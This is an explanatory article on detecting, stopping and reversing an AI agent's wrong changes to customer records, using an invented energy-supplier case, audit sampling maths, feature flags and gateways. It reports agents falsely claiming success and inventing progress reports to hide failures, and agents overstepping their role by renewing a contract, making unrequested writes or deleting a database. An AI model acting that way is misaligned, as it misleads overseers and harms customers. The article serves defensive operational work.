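# Stopping and undoing an AI agent's wrong changes to customer records

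## What happens when an AI agent changes customer records wrongly?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions, such as editing a record, as well as write text. Firms now let agents do customer-service work that once needed a clerk with a login, such as changing an address, moving a booking, switching a tariff or issuing a refund. Each of these is a write, an action that creates, changes or deletes stored data. The writes that matter most go to a system of record, the database a firm treats as the authoritative version of a customer's details.

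When an AI agent changes some customer records wrongly, the firm has to find the bad changes among the good, stop the agent from making more, correct the records, and sort out any bills and payments that went through in the meantime. Engineers had methods for this long before agents existed, because people and ordinary programs corrupt data too, though agents introduce errors in a different way.

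### From a request to a stored value

Suppose a customer asks in a chat window for the cheaper night-time tariff. A layer of software around the model, called a harness, sends the model her message, the firm's standing instructions and a list of the available tools. The model produces a short structured request to use the tariff tool on her account with the new tariff code. The harness passes this request to the tool, so the model never accesses the database directly. The database checks that the tool's credential permits tariff changes and that the code is one of the firm's codes, then replaces the old code with it. The model receives a confirmation and writes the customer a friendly reply.

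Those checks cover permission and format. The model has already decided which tariff is right for this customer, based on her wording and the firm's instructions, and in a set-up like this one no later step checks that decision.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, compares how an employee, a conventional program and an agent would process the same invoice. The employee asks about anything that looks odd, and the program stops when the input falls outside its rules. Firms want agents because they can interpret the correspondence and adapt, but an agent may also continue when an employee or a program would have stopped. In OpenAI's example, an invoice agent finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be within limits, but renewing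 means signing a contract, which is not part of the agent's job.

Once the database holds the new value, downstream systems use it. These are systems that read customer records or rely on the agent's service, such as billing. The billing program takes the tariff code, applies its prices to the meter reading and produces a bill. A payment program then collects the money from the customer's bank. Correcting the tariff code afterwards doesn't change the bill or the bank balance. Jobs like billing often run in batches overnight, so a wrong code can sit in the database all day without costing anyone money, then produce hundreds of wrong bills within minutes.

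### Why nobody notices

People quickly notice outages and large deletions. When a coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a software company, in April 2026, the car-rental firms that relied on its software soon noticed that their reservations had disappeared. A wrong edit is harder to notice. If an agent gives a customer the wrong tariff code, the code is still valid, in the correct field and format, and right for thousands of other customers. The database logs the write as a success. The customer is often best placed to spot the error, but she may not read her bill closely.

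*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a study for the security company Cyera, uses the term "silent integrity failure" for damage that is not immediately visible. Examples include fabricated records that pass for real data and corrupted data that makes later queries return wrong results without alerting the operator.

In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, the consultant CJ Combs describes an agent he recently helped deploy at a cleaning business. Employees upload a form when they finish a job, and the agent decides whether to update an existing record or create a new one. If it wrongly chooses to update, it overwrites a good record, which makes the timeline of jobs inaccurate and can affect payouts. Combs has since added a second agent that holds new records in a temporary buffer and checks for duplicates and other signs of overwriting, so that an employee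 can undo the mistake. IT Brew presents the overwriting as a risk and reports no actual wrong payout, so the case is evidence that such an error could easily arise, but it doesn't establish how often one does.

### The energy supplier

In an invented example, an energy supplier's agent makes 600 account changes an hour, day and night. At 09:00 on Monday, someone at the supplier changes the agent's instructions, and from then on it writes the wrong tariff in 5% of its changes, or 30 records an hour. Bills run at 02:00 on Tuesday, and nobody notices the problem until 09:00 that day.

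| Time | Changes since 09:00 Monday | Wrong | Wrong and already billed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday 02:00 (bills run) | 10,200 | 510 | 510 |
| Tuesday 09:00 (someone notices) | 14,400 | 720 | 510 |

If every change concerns a different account and the bill run covers all the accounts the agent had changed by then, the supplier has 510 customers with a wrong tariff and a wrong bill, and 210 with a wrong tariff and no bill yet. The agent also made 13,680 correct changes that customers are counting on, and any repair has to leave those in place.

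Because of the bill run, some hours of delay do much more harm than others. If someone had noticed the problem at 01:00 on Tuesday and the supplier had held the bills back, there would have been 480 wrong records and no wrong bills. The eight hours from 01:00 to 09:00 added 240 wrong records and 510 wrong bills.

### Detecting, containing, recovering

Security and operations teams divide incident response into stages, and four are enough for wrong edits: detect, contain, recover, and prevent recurrence. Draft guidance from the US standards agency, NIST, in 2024 used a similar cycle of detect, respond and recover, with lessons from each incident feeding back into improvement. The final version, NIST (2025), issued in April 2025, treats preparation as broader work that supports the response but sits outside the cycle. A firm has to build both of the usual remedies for a misbehaving agent, the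 kill switch and rollback, before it needs them. OpenAI's guide lists "stop, contain, recover and learn", which starts after someone has noticed the problem, but noticing a wrong edit may take longer than any of the later stages.

Detection at the energy supplier includes both noticing an odd-looking tariff on Tuesday morning and working out which 720 of the 14,400 changes are wrong.

It should act without waiting for that list. Containment means stopping further harm before repairing the harm already done. Here, the agent must be stopped from writing wrong tariffs, which it is still doing at a rate of 30 an hour, and the 210 wrong records without a bill must be kept out of the next bill run. The second step is done in the billing system and does not involve the agent.

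Recovery means bringing records and their consequences to the state they should be in now, which may differ from their state before the error. For example, if the agent got a customer's tariff wrong on Monday afternoon and the customer phoned that evening to pick a different one, restoring Monday morning's tariff would be a second error. Prevention comes last, when the supplier corrects the faulty instruction and finds out why no test caught it.

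Two tools come up at almost every stage. A feature flag is a setting that software checks while it runs, so people can switch a function on or off without releasing new code. A kill switch is a control, often a feature flag, that immediately stops an agent or one of its abilities. The supplier might have one switch for the whole agent and another for the tariff tool alone, so that it could stop tariff changes while address changes continued. The narrower switch has an advantage because stopping a service outright can hurt the people who depend on it.

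Rollback, the other tool, causes more confusion because it can mean returning either software or data to an earlier state. If the supplier rolls back the software, it reinstates the instructions the agent had before 09:00 on Monday. This stops new errors but leaves the 720 wrong tariffs in place. Rolling back the data restores earlier values to the records, but the faulty instruction remains in force, so the agent keeps writing wrong tariffs at the same rate. The supplier needs the software rollback to contain the problem and some form of data rollback to recover from it, though neither recalls bills that have already been sent.

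### How common is this?

The published incident counts and surveys don't show what share of agents' changes turn out to be wrong. The counts include only incidents that became public, the surveys rely on what managers are willing to report, and both mix wrong edits with other problems.

The most detailed count is Cyera's, for which Halamish and Tokarev collected 7,246 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 through May 2026. The reports came from the AI Incident Database (a public catalogue), OECD trackers, the security press and forum threads about production failures. They used the language model Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the data, pick out the cases where an agent had done the damage and sort them into groups. Cyera's researchers then reviewed the results by hand and adjusted them. This left 344 cases relevant to businesses, including 188 in which an AI system harmed an organisation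 with no outside attacker involved. They count 65 deletions and 23 silent integrity failures.

These numbers may be unreliable. Halamish and Tokarev do not report how often the human reviewers overruled the model, so readers cannot judge how many cases were close calls. Their three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, and they do not explain how the total of 218 fits with either 188 or 344. Cyera also sells data-security software, so it benefits if the problem looks large. Another vendor, StackGen, went through almost 180,000 public records and found at least nine cases since last year of agents wiping data or destroying live systems, according to Channel Dive. The gap between nine and 65 suggests that the counts depend heavily on the choice of sources and definitions.

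Halamish and Tokarev believe, however, that they are seeing only a fraction of the true total, because firms prefer to keep such incidents quiet. Wrong edits are probably under-reported even more, since firms can't report errors they haven't noticed. The cases include nearly three deletions for every silent failure, but this may be more because deletions are easier to notice than because they happen more often. The 23 cases also include incidents other than edits to customer records. The one that Halamish and Tokarev describe at length involves an agent that invented progress reports to cover up failures in its own work.

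Surveys can reach incidents that never became public. Enterprise Management Associates surveyed 202 technology and security leaders for the security vendor Cequence. Of these, 65% had seen an agent act outside its intended scope, and 29% reported a measurable impact on the organisation (Mascellino, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, 2026). In a Harris Poll of 685 chief information officers for the software company Dataiku, 31% across eight countries and 53% in the UK had seen an agent break company policy, with consequences for the business or its customers (The News International, *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue*, 2026). The highest figure comes from Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026), in which 98% of organisations had been through a "disruptive agent-related incident". Rubrik, which sells tools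 for undoing agents' mistakes, supported that survey.

Survey figures range from 29% to 98%, mostly because the surveys counted different things. They rarely count wrong edits separately. The closest figure comes from Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), which the vendor Token Security commissioned. In that survey, 65% of organisations had at least one agent-related incident in the past year. Claw Times, a second-hand source, lists "unintended actions in business processes" among the consequences, at 41%. If that means 41% of the firms with incidents, it is about a quarter of all firms surveyed. The figure could also include actions other than wrong edits, such as sending an email to the wrong person.

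### The 74% figure

IT Pro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* reports that 74% of firms have rolled back a customer-service agent. The figure comes from Sinch, a company that sells business messaging and calling services. According to Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026), the question was whether a deployed agent had ever been "rolled back or shut down due to a governance failure". It did not ask specifically about wrong changes to customer records.

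That question is about withdrawn agents, so a firm could truthfully answer yes without having repaired any records, or no after correcting thousands while its agent kept running. The listed reasons also don't include wrong records. Exposure of personal data was the most common reason, at about 31%, followed by hallucination or risk to the brand at just over 20% and a lack of auditability at about 16%. An agent that wrote wrong tariffs would have to be counted under hallucination or "other governance reason", and the second of these drew only about 5% of answers.

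An independent panel company recruited the survey's 2,527 respondents in January 2026, all of them decision-makers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, according to Sinch's *About "The AI Production Paradox" research* (2026). The 74% applies only to organisations that had already put an agent into service. IT Pro gives that group as nearly two-thirds of respondents, so the 74% amounts to about half of everyone surveyed. Because the question includes the word "ever", a single withdrawal at any time counts as a yes.

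Sinch also found a higher rate, 81%, among firms that call their guardrails fully mature. Sinch suggests that these firms have better monitoring and so see failures that others miss. That may be right, or they may have run more agents for longer and so had more occasions to withdraw one. Sinch's data give this second explanation some support, at least in financial services, where the firms with the most mature guardrails were also the furthest along in deployment.

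Other surveys use "rollback" to mean repairing what an agent did. IDM's *AI Agent Security Gaps Widen* reports that 88% of the 1,625 IT and security leaders Rubrik Zero Labs (2026) surveyed said they could not roll back agent actions without disrupting their systems. In the Economist Enterprise survey, only 30% had robust, fully tested rollback. The samples differ, and a sponsor profits from the worry, so the percentages can't be compared precisely. Even so, it seems that many large firms have managed to take an agent out of service, but few are ready to reverse the changes it made.

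Firms are also slow to notice. In the Dataiku poll, 68% of the UK's chief information officers said they would need more than 24 hours to detect a malicious agent, so the energy supplier's lost day is a realistic assumption. Only 49% could produce an audit trail of an agent's actions. Without one, the supplier would know on Tuesday morning that something was wrong with its tariffs but would have no list of the 14,400 changes to search.

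## How does a firm find out which records are wrong?

The energy supplier has to notice that something is wrong with its tariffs, then find the 720 bad changes among the 14,400. Both steps require comparing the database records with what each customer asked for, which ordinary monitoring doesn't do.

### What ordinary monitoring measures

Operations teams mostly watch for failures, slow responses and unusual volume or cost. AWS's *Operational recovery and consumption monitoring*, guidance for firms that run agents, asks for automatic cutoffs when an agent fails and a way to detect agents that exceed their expected limits. An agent that writes wrong tariffs at its usual pace triggers neither, because its requests all succeed and cost the same as usual.

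*OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated office tasks for agents, describes a case in which a user asked an agent to turn off an automatic email reply. The agent found the right account and used the right tool, but it sent the word "False" as text where the system needed the logical value false. Software commonly treats any non-empty text as true, so the automatic reply stayed on. The tool returned no error, and the agent told the user the job was done, quoting the updated record as proof.

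### Why the agent's own report is weak evidence

After each write, the tool sends the agent a receipt, a short message confirming the change. A receipt confirms only that the write happened, so the value may still be wrong. This is easy to miss because ordinary software produces receipts, which makes them look more trustworthy than anything the model writes.

An agent can declare a task done when the result is wrong. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies how edits to an agent's history affect its recovery from mistakes, but its figures from November 2026 also show how often this can happen. Its cases come from AgentCE-Bench, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with known right answers) in which an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up the correct value for each square. Agents declared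 1,074 of 1,350 episodes done. In 393 of those, or 37%, the grid held a wrong value that the agent's own receipt had confirmed as set.

Pakhomov and colleagues warn against reading this as a rate for agents in real use. On AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, all 72 writes that the tools reported as successful did reach the database. This doesn't show whether the values written were correct.

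Occasionally even a tool's own confirmation of a change is false. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), an audit of test environments, lists a tool in a medical benchmark that returned "executed successfully" without writing anything. In another benchmark, a car-rental tool included the end time in its confirmation but left it out of the stored booking. These bugs are in test software, but a firm's own tools could easily have similar ones.

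The agent's statements to the customer are even less reliable. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from eight model families, each graded by whether the final stored data matched the correct result. Of the 1,730 that failed, 616 ended with the agent claiming to have completed the action, such as a refund that the database had no record of. These false successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 48% in retail, or about one in ten of all conversations in those two fields. Their share of failures ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to write out reasons why the action must have worked instead of checking whether it had.

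In telecom the share was only 3%. The simulated customer there could also check the state of the service, for instance by looking at the phone, which may have kept the agent's claims accurate. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, since only one field worked this way and it produced just 15 false successes.

Agents overclaim in other kinds of office work too. In *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026), a benchmark from the workflow-software company Zapier, Claude Opus reported success in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini in 91%. Newer models have since replaced all three, but *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (November 2026) still gives many examples. Of the unfaithful claims it catalogues, 235 (69%) overstated what the work had achieved. One agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had put its changes on the wrong branch, a mistake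 much like updating the wrong customer's account.

A firm can have a second AI model read each conversation and judge whether the agent succeeded, but such models did poorly in Advani's tests. Advani tried five models with several sets of instructions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect sorting of false successes from real ones, none scored above 0.65, even when given the full task specification. The models treated confident closing language as a sign that the work was complete.

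Later judges err in different directions. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), GPT-5 mini accepted 57% of failed conversations, while GPT-6 Sol rejected 79% of successful ones. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted about a quarter of failed conversations and rejected about a quarter of successful ones. GPT-6 Sol may have rejected so many partly because the agents' instructions forbid calling a tool and replying in the same turn, a rule the database check ignores. A firm that relied on GPT-6 Sol would still have to reopen most of its good changes.

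A much simpler program did better in Advani's tests. It scores conversations by the words they contain, after training on examples that the benchmark's own grading and a set of text patterns had sorted into false and real successes. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of conversations, it caught 72% of the false successes, against 13% for the best AI judge. Half of the conversations it flagged were fine, and adapting it to a new line of business took 50 to 100 labelled examples each of false and real successes. It can help staff decide which conversations to read first, but a low score doesn't prove that a record is correct.

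### How often the stored data is wrong

Several benchmarks grade the data an agent leaves behind rather than the agent's report. Their results vary too much for a firm to use them to estimate its own agent's error rate.

*WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) reports the lowest rates. Its 690 tasks take place in a small simulated office with 200 customer records. Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7% of them and took a harmful wrong action, such as emailing the wrong person, in 1.9%, compared with 26% for GPT-4 in 2024. Styles and Miller call their completion rates optimistic for real use because a real workplace holds far more data and models may have seen these public tasks in training.

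Agents appear to do much worse in banking. In *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) simulated support conversations in which the agent must find the bank's rules among roughly 700 documents before acting on an account. *Learning on the Job* (2026) explains that the agent passes only if it leaves the database in exactly the state computed beforehand. The best models passed about 25.5% of the time in March. By December, the top score on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* was 51.3%.

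Scores on AutomationBench have risen faster, from a best overall score of 9.9% in April to top scores in early December of 46% on support tasks and 65% on finance tasks, according to Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*. In one sample task, the agent must mark a deal with Meridian Corp as won. The customer database also contains Meridian Solutions and Meridian Corporation, each with a similar deal, and the agent fails if it updates either of those deals. Zapier made the tasks hard on purpose. On simple tasks with explicit instructions, even the small model Haiku 4.5 scored 97%.

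Part of the difference comes from strict grading, since an AutomationBench task fails if any check fails. Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* instead measures the share of objectives completed. Gemini 4 Neon completes 94% of them, but scores only 79.3% when it must also break no business rules. So the agent usually does what the user asked, but fairly often breaks a rule as well.

An agent can fail a task by never making a required change, and a list of everything it changed won't include that omission. Across 124 combinations of model and software, Liu and colleagues found the final database correct in a median of 82.6% of tasks. Among the best-scoring combination's database failures, the agent wrote to the wrong record or entered a wrong value in 60%, never made the required write in 28%, and made redundant or duplicate writes in 11%. The ten models they tested most widely were all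 Chinese and the requests were in Chinese, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

Some agents make the requested change correctly but also make another that nobody asked for. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests 11 models on email, calendar and ticket tasks. In 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal, the agent also made an unauthorised write. Ambiguous requests caused most of these writes, and the rate falls to 4.1% when the ambiguous tasks are excluded. The instructions told agents to ask when a request was unclear, but in 38.8% of such cases they picked an interpretation and made a write instead.

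### Signals that work

A customer's complaint is often the first sign that a record is wrong, but it usually comes after the bill. Complaints also underrepresent errors in the customer's favor, since a customer whose refund is too large has little reason to call. The supplier could learn of errors sooner by sending each customer the old and new tariff as soon as a change goes through. Software should read those values from the database, because a summary written by the agent may describe the intended change instead of the actual one.

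Validity rules are tests that a record must pass whatever the customer wanted. For example, a night-time tariff needs a meter that records night use, a refund can't exceed the payment, and a yes-or-no setting can't contain text. The rules take little enough computing to run on every write. A strict type check would have stopped the "False" error. Validity rules can't catch an update to the wrong Meridian, because that record would still be valid.

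Rules can also apply to totals. Suppose 150 of the supplier's 600 hourly changes are tariff changes, and the faulty instruction always produces the same wrong code. That code would gain about 30 accounts an hour from 09:00 on Monday, and an hourly chart of tariff codes might show the jump before lunch. If the errors were spread across twenty codes, the chart would show very little.

Reconciliation means comparing each write with the request that led to it. The grading method in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, which uses no AI judge, is a good model. It reduces each successful write to the tool, the action, the record, the fields changed and whether the effect reaches anyone outside the organisation. It then compares these details with the writes the request permitted and counts anything else as a violation.

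In the benchmark, the researchers wrote down in advance what each request permitted. A firm has only the customer's own words, which may be vague, so it can ask the customer to confirm a structured summary with the account number, new tariff and start date before the agent changes the record. Software can then compare the summaries with the database overnight. It should look for a summary behind every change, to find changes nobody requested, and for a change behind every summary, to find requests the agent never carried out.

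### How many records to check

A random audit can catch errors that nobody anticipated, which complaints, rules and reconciliation can all miss. Someone picks changes at random, reads the original request for each and decides whether the stored value is right.

Suppose a share *p* of the agent's changes is wrong. The chance that one randomly chosen change is correct is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* of them are all correct is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing at least one error is therefore:

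1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong record, *n* must be at least log(0.05) / log(1 − *p*). If *p* is 5%, this is 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 checks. The last column below assumes three minutes per check.

| Error rate | Checks for a 95% chance of seeing an error | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 3 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 15 hours |
| 0.5% | 598 | 30 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 150 hours |

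The number of records to check is roughly three divided by the error rate. The total number of records hardly matters, so 59 checks work about as well for a million changes as for 14,400.

Checking changes soon after they are made can reveal errors before they reach customers' bills. If a clerk at the supplier had checked ten random changes every hour from 09:00 on Monday, the chance of finding at least one wrong tariff would have been 40% in the first hour and 95% by 15:00, eleven hours before the bills run. Checking 60 changes in one batch on Tuesday morning would have taken the same work but come after 510 wrong bills.

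A firm can find errors with fewer checks if it can guess which kind of change contains them and samples only that kind. Suppose 5% of the agent's changes are wrong, a quarter of its changes concern tariffs, and all the errors are among those. Then 20% of the tariff changes are wrong, and checking 14 of them at random gives about a 96% chance of finding at least one error. But the firm will miss any errors in the changes it doesn't sample, such as changes to addresses.

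The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every error. An auditor who spots only 70% of them needs 85 checks instead of 59 to detect a 5% error rate. Hiding the agent's closing message from the auditor probably helps, because confident wording easily misled the AI judges.

A sample with no errors can still leave many wrong changes undetected. After 59 clean checks, the supplier can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the changes are wrong, which could still mean up to 700 errors a day. At the 1.9% rate of harmful actions in Styles and Miller's best result, 59 checks would find no errors about one time in three.

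### From one wrong record to all of them

Once somebody has confirmed a wrong record, the supplier needs the rest. The search starts from a list of every write made under the agent's own identity, meaning a login or credential that no person and no other program uses. The log behind that list should hold these fields for each write:

| Field | Example | What the supplier can do with it |
|---|---|---|
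| Record | Account 48213 | Find the customer |
| Field | Tariff code | Set address changes aside |
| Before-image | STANDARD | See what the write replaced |
| New value | NIGHT-2 | Check whether the record still holds it |
| Time | Monday 14:07 | Place the write before or after the fault began |
| Agent version | Instructions 14, model and tool versions | Group writes by the set-up that produced them |
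| Triggering request | Link to the customer's chat | Decide whether the new value is right |

A before-image is a saved copy of a value from just before a write changed it. The supplier will also need it to restore records. The database or the tool should produce the log, because a log written by the agent is only another of the agent's own accounts of what it did. The log should also record the value actually stored, including its type, since a logged request may look correct even when the stored result is wrong.

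Suppose the supplier had let the agent use a clerk's login to save effort. The clerk herself made 80 changes on Monday, so the log now has 14,480 changes under her name. The overnight changes clearly came from the agent, because they were made at 600 an hour outside the clerk's working hours. But the firm can't reliably tell which of the changes made during her working hours were hers and which were the agent's.

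One of the clerk's 80 changes is for the customer who phoned on Monday evening to choose a different tariff, but it appears in the log as the agent's. The supplier therefore can't safely treat it as suspect or as a deliberate choice. It also can't calculate the agent's error rate, or cancel the agent's login without locking out the clerk. Two agents that share a service account cause the same problems.

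The earliest complaint shows only the latest time the fault could have started. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error typically entered 18% of the way through a run and became visible after a median of another 67% of the run. An AI model did the tracing, and the tasks were mostly question answering, so the exact figures won't carry over to tariffs, but the delay between an error and its symptom probably will.

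A natural first step is to check which version of the agent made the wrong changes. In the log, the agent's instructions change at 09:00 on Monday, and every confirmed error comes later. To test whether the errors began with the new instructions, the supplier can check 59 randomly chosen record changes from the preceding week. If all are correct, a 5% error rate in that week is unlikely. If any are wrong, the fault is older than the new instructions, and the supplier has to search earlier changes too.

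Sometimes errors start without a change in the version column. AWS warns of "silent drift" between an agent's behaviour and a firm's current business rules. If the pricing team withdraws a tariff on a Friday and nobody updates the agent, the errors start that Friday even though the agent hasn't changed. If an agent has always guessed at ambiguous requests, the errors may go back to its first day in service, and the supplier would have to search its whole history.

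Of the 14,400 changes, 3,600 concern tariffs. Where the customer named a tariff or confirmed a summary, software can tell whether the change was wrong by comparing the request with the new value. If that leaves 600 unclear conversations, staff will need about 30 hours to read them and will have to ask some customers what they meant. It makes sense to start with accounts that have a bill or payment due.

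The comparison requires the right answer for each request, so somebody has to work out the correct tariff rule before the search begins. Running the requests through the faulty agent again would mostly reproduce its errors. The supplier also has to search Monday's tariff change requests for any that have no matching write, because those customers are not on the list of 14,400.

A supplier can estimate how many wrong changes its search missed by auditing a random sample of those the search marked as correct. Suppose the search correctly marks 700 changes as wrong but misses 20 others, which are among the 13,700 it marks as correct. If the supplier checks 598 of the 13,700 and finds no error, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of them, or about 68, are wrong. A sample of that size has a 58% chance of including at least one of the 20 errors. Each error found may also reveal a pattern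 that the search can then look for in all the records.

Complaints give a second estimate, as long as nobody used them to build the list. If 36 customers have complained about tariffs that turned out to be wrong, and 35 of them are among the 700, the search caught about 97% of the errors that customers noticed. It may have caught a smaller share of all errors, because an error that is obvious to a customer is often easy for a search to find too. Customers and the search are most likely to both miss wrong tariffs that save the customer money.

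## How does a feature flag stop an agent, and what does it not stop?

At 09:00 on Tuesday an operator at the energy supplier wants to stop the wrong tariff changes. The tariff tool is behind a feature flag, so she turns the flag off on a control page. Whether this blocks the next wrong change depends on how fast the new setting reaches the tool and when the tool reads it.

### From the click to the blocked write

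Many firms rent their flag system from a specialist company such as LaunchDarkly. LaunchDarkly's *Key Concepts* describes how a flag setting reaches the tool that uses it. The supplier builds a LaunchDarkly code library into the tariff tool. When a server running the tool starts, the library downloads every flag setting and keeps a copy in memory. LaunchDarkly keeps the master copy in its central service and updates a worldwide network of cache servers whenever someone changes a flag.

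The operator's click changes the master copy. LaunchDarkly then pushes the new value over a connection that each server keeps open, and it usually arrives in under 200 milliseconds. Some firms set the library to check for changes at intervals instead, typically every 30 to 60 seconds. ConfigCat, another flag service, keeps a downloaded setting for 60 seconds by default, according to its *Polling Modes & Caching* documentation. The supplier's agent makes ten changes a minute, so a one-minute delay allows up to ten more changes, with a 40% chance that at least one is wrong.

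In the last step, just before the write, a line of code in the tool reads the flag from the server's own memory, which takes less than a millisecond. If the flag is off, the tool returns a refusal and sends nothing to the database.

### When the software reads the flag

Suppose ten copies of the agent share the supplier's work, each making 60 changes an hour, and the harness gives each copy a batch of 120 customer requests as one task, which takes two hours. If the harness reads the flag only when a task starts, a copy that began a batch at 08:50 on Tuesday will keep changing tariffs until 10:50, even though the operator turned the flag off at 09:00.

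If the batches started at evenly spaced times, the ten copies have an average of one hour's work left at the click. They will make another 600 changes, including 30 wrong tariffs. Reading the flag before every write would prevent nearly all of those 30.

The delay could also let wrong changes continue after a stop made before the bill run. If the operator had clicked at 01:00, an hour before the run, the unfinished batches would still have added about 22 wrong tariffs by 02:00.

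In AI Engineer's *Agents Need Feature Flags* (2026), a write-up of a conference talk, the engineer Sachin Gupta lists this as a common way for an installed flag to fail. He recommends rereading the flag at every turn of a conversation and before each tool runs. He also lists failures caused by caching. Some firms store a model's answers and reuse them to save money, so an answer produced under the old instructions can reappear after the flag changes.

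Gupta illustrates a good stop with a runaway agent that triggers an alert after 15 seconds. The operator clicks to stop it at 22 seconds, the running processes detect the flag at 26, and costs level off at 30. These timings come from a simulation he made up for the talk, so they are a design target, not evidence of what firms achieve. His alert also depends on a jump in tool calls, which the supplier's agent never produced.

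### If the flag service is down

Programmers write a fallback value into the code for when the library has no setting. If LaunchDarkly becomes unreachable, servers already running keep the last value they received. Servers that start during the outage can't download a value, so they use the fallback, according to LaunchDarkly's support pages.

If the flag service fails before the supplier's operator turns the flag off, the running servers keep the value "on" and she can't use the flag to change it. A fallback value of "off" doesn't help, because those servers aren't using the fallback. She needs another way to stop the agent, such as cancelling its login.

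If the service fails after she clicks, the running servers keep the flag "off". But cloud systems often start new servers automatically to replace a crashed one or handle more traffic. If the fallback is "on", each new server would resume the wrong tariff changes.

Datadog, a monitoring company that also offers flags, recommends a fallback that leaves the feature on, so that a connection fault doesn't turn it off by accident. LaunchDarkly gives similar general advice but suggests a more restrictive value for high-security or compliance-related functions. Changing a customer's tariff or paying a refund probably belongs with those exceptions, since most such requests can wait an hour. Looking up a balance can safely stay on. With the restrictive setting, an outage at the flag company may also stop some tariff changes.

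A firm can reduce this risk by running a relay, a small server of its own that saves the last known flag values to disk and sends them to new servers. LaunchDarkly recommends at least three relays in two separate data-centre zones. The relay would keep new servers from using the fallback, but it can't pass on a flag change that it never received.

### Why the check belongs outside the agent

If the supplier adds a sentence to the agent's instructions telling it not to change tariffs, the model may not obey. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* points out that a model can produce a harmful action with complete confidence, and that it can't reliably tell its instructions from commands an attacker has hidden in a message or a tool's reply. AWS advises firms to treat the model as untrusted and to enforce limits outside it. Another instruction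 is an especially poor safeguard at the supplier, where faulty instructions caused the errors.

Removing the tariff tool from the list that the harness sends to the model works better, since a model is unlikely to request a tool it has never seen. But a model in the middle of a conversation may still have the old list, so Gupta wants the software to check the flag both when it builds the list and before it runs a tool. Staff can also detach a tool from an agent's configuration in AgentControl, LaunchDarkly's product for managing agents. But LaunchDarkly notes that the customer's own application runs the tools, so that application has to refuse calls to a detached one.

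The refusal can come from the tool itself or from a gateway, a server that receives every tool request and decides whether to pass it on. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells such a gateway in its AgentCore platform, and the rules for it became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Once a firm attaches a set of rules, the gateway blocks every request that no rule allows. The list of tools it gives the model also leaves out any that the rules always forbid.

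A rule can depend on the contents of a request. One of AWS's examples allows refunds only below $500, and another lets "Platinum" customers have a bulk discount on orders of 50 items or more. The customer's tier comes from a signed login token, so the model can't alter it. But the model supplies the order quantity, and the gateway checks only that it is at least 50. A wrong quantity of 60 would pass, just as a wrong but valid tariff code would.

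The supplier could add a temporary rule that forbids any change to the code NIGHT-2 but doesn't affect the other codes. With a central gateway, staff can read all the rules in one place, which AWS considers easier to audit than checks scattered over many tools. But the gateway controls only requests that pass through it. If the agent also has a tool that runs database commands directly, the supplier must route that tool through the gateway or put a check inside the tool.

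### How much to switch off

In the same hypothetical example, the agent makes 600 changes an hour, of which 150 are tariff changes, and all 30 errors are in those tariff changes. The supplier could prepare several switches that each stop a different amount of the agent's work.

| What the operator turns off | Correct changes blocked per hour | Wrong changes still made per hour | What has to be true |
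|---|---|---|---|
| The whole agent | 570, and all answers to questions | 0 | Nothing further |
| All writes (read-only mode) | 570 | 0 | The agent's answers are still reliable |
| The tariff tool | 120 | 0 | Only tariff changes are wrong |
| One field or value, such as the code NIGHT-2 | Correct moves to NIGHT-2 | 0 | Every error uses that code |
| Tariff changes for one customer group | Correct tariff changes in that group | Any outside the group | The fault affects only that group |
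| Instructions 14, with version 13 taking over | 0 | 0 | The fault arrived with version 14 |
| Tariff changes without staff approval | 0, but with a delay | Any that reviewers miss | Enough staff are available |

In read-only mode the agent can look up records and answer questions but can't change anything. The smaller switches in the table block less good work, but the operator has to know more about what the agent is getting wrong before she can rely on them. At 09:00 on Tuesday she may have seen only a few wrong tariffs and not know whether addresses are wrong too.

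AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP05 Implement dynamic capability toggling* calls it disproportionate to take an entire agent offline because one feature malfunctions. That seems right once someone has identified the feature. Until then, the operator could block all writes and restore them one tool at a time as each passes its checks, though blocking all writes also causes problems for customers.

Human approval takes a lot of labour. At three minutes a change, 150 tariff changes an hour need 7.5 hours of staff time every hour, or eight people working through the night. Gupta's talk describes three levels of autonomy that a flag can select. The agent can recommend a change for a person to make, prepare one for a person to confirm with a click, or make it alone. The second level takes less staff time than the first, but a hurried reviewer can easily approve a wrong tariff that looks normal.

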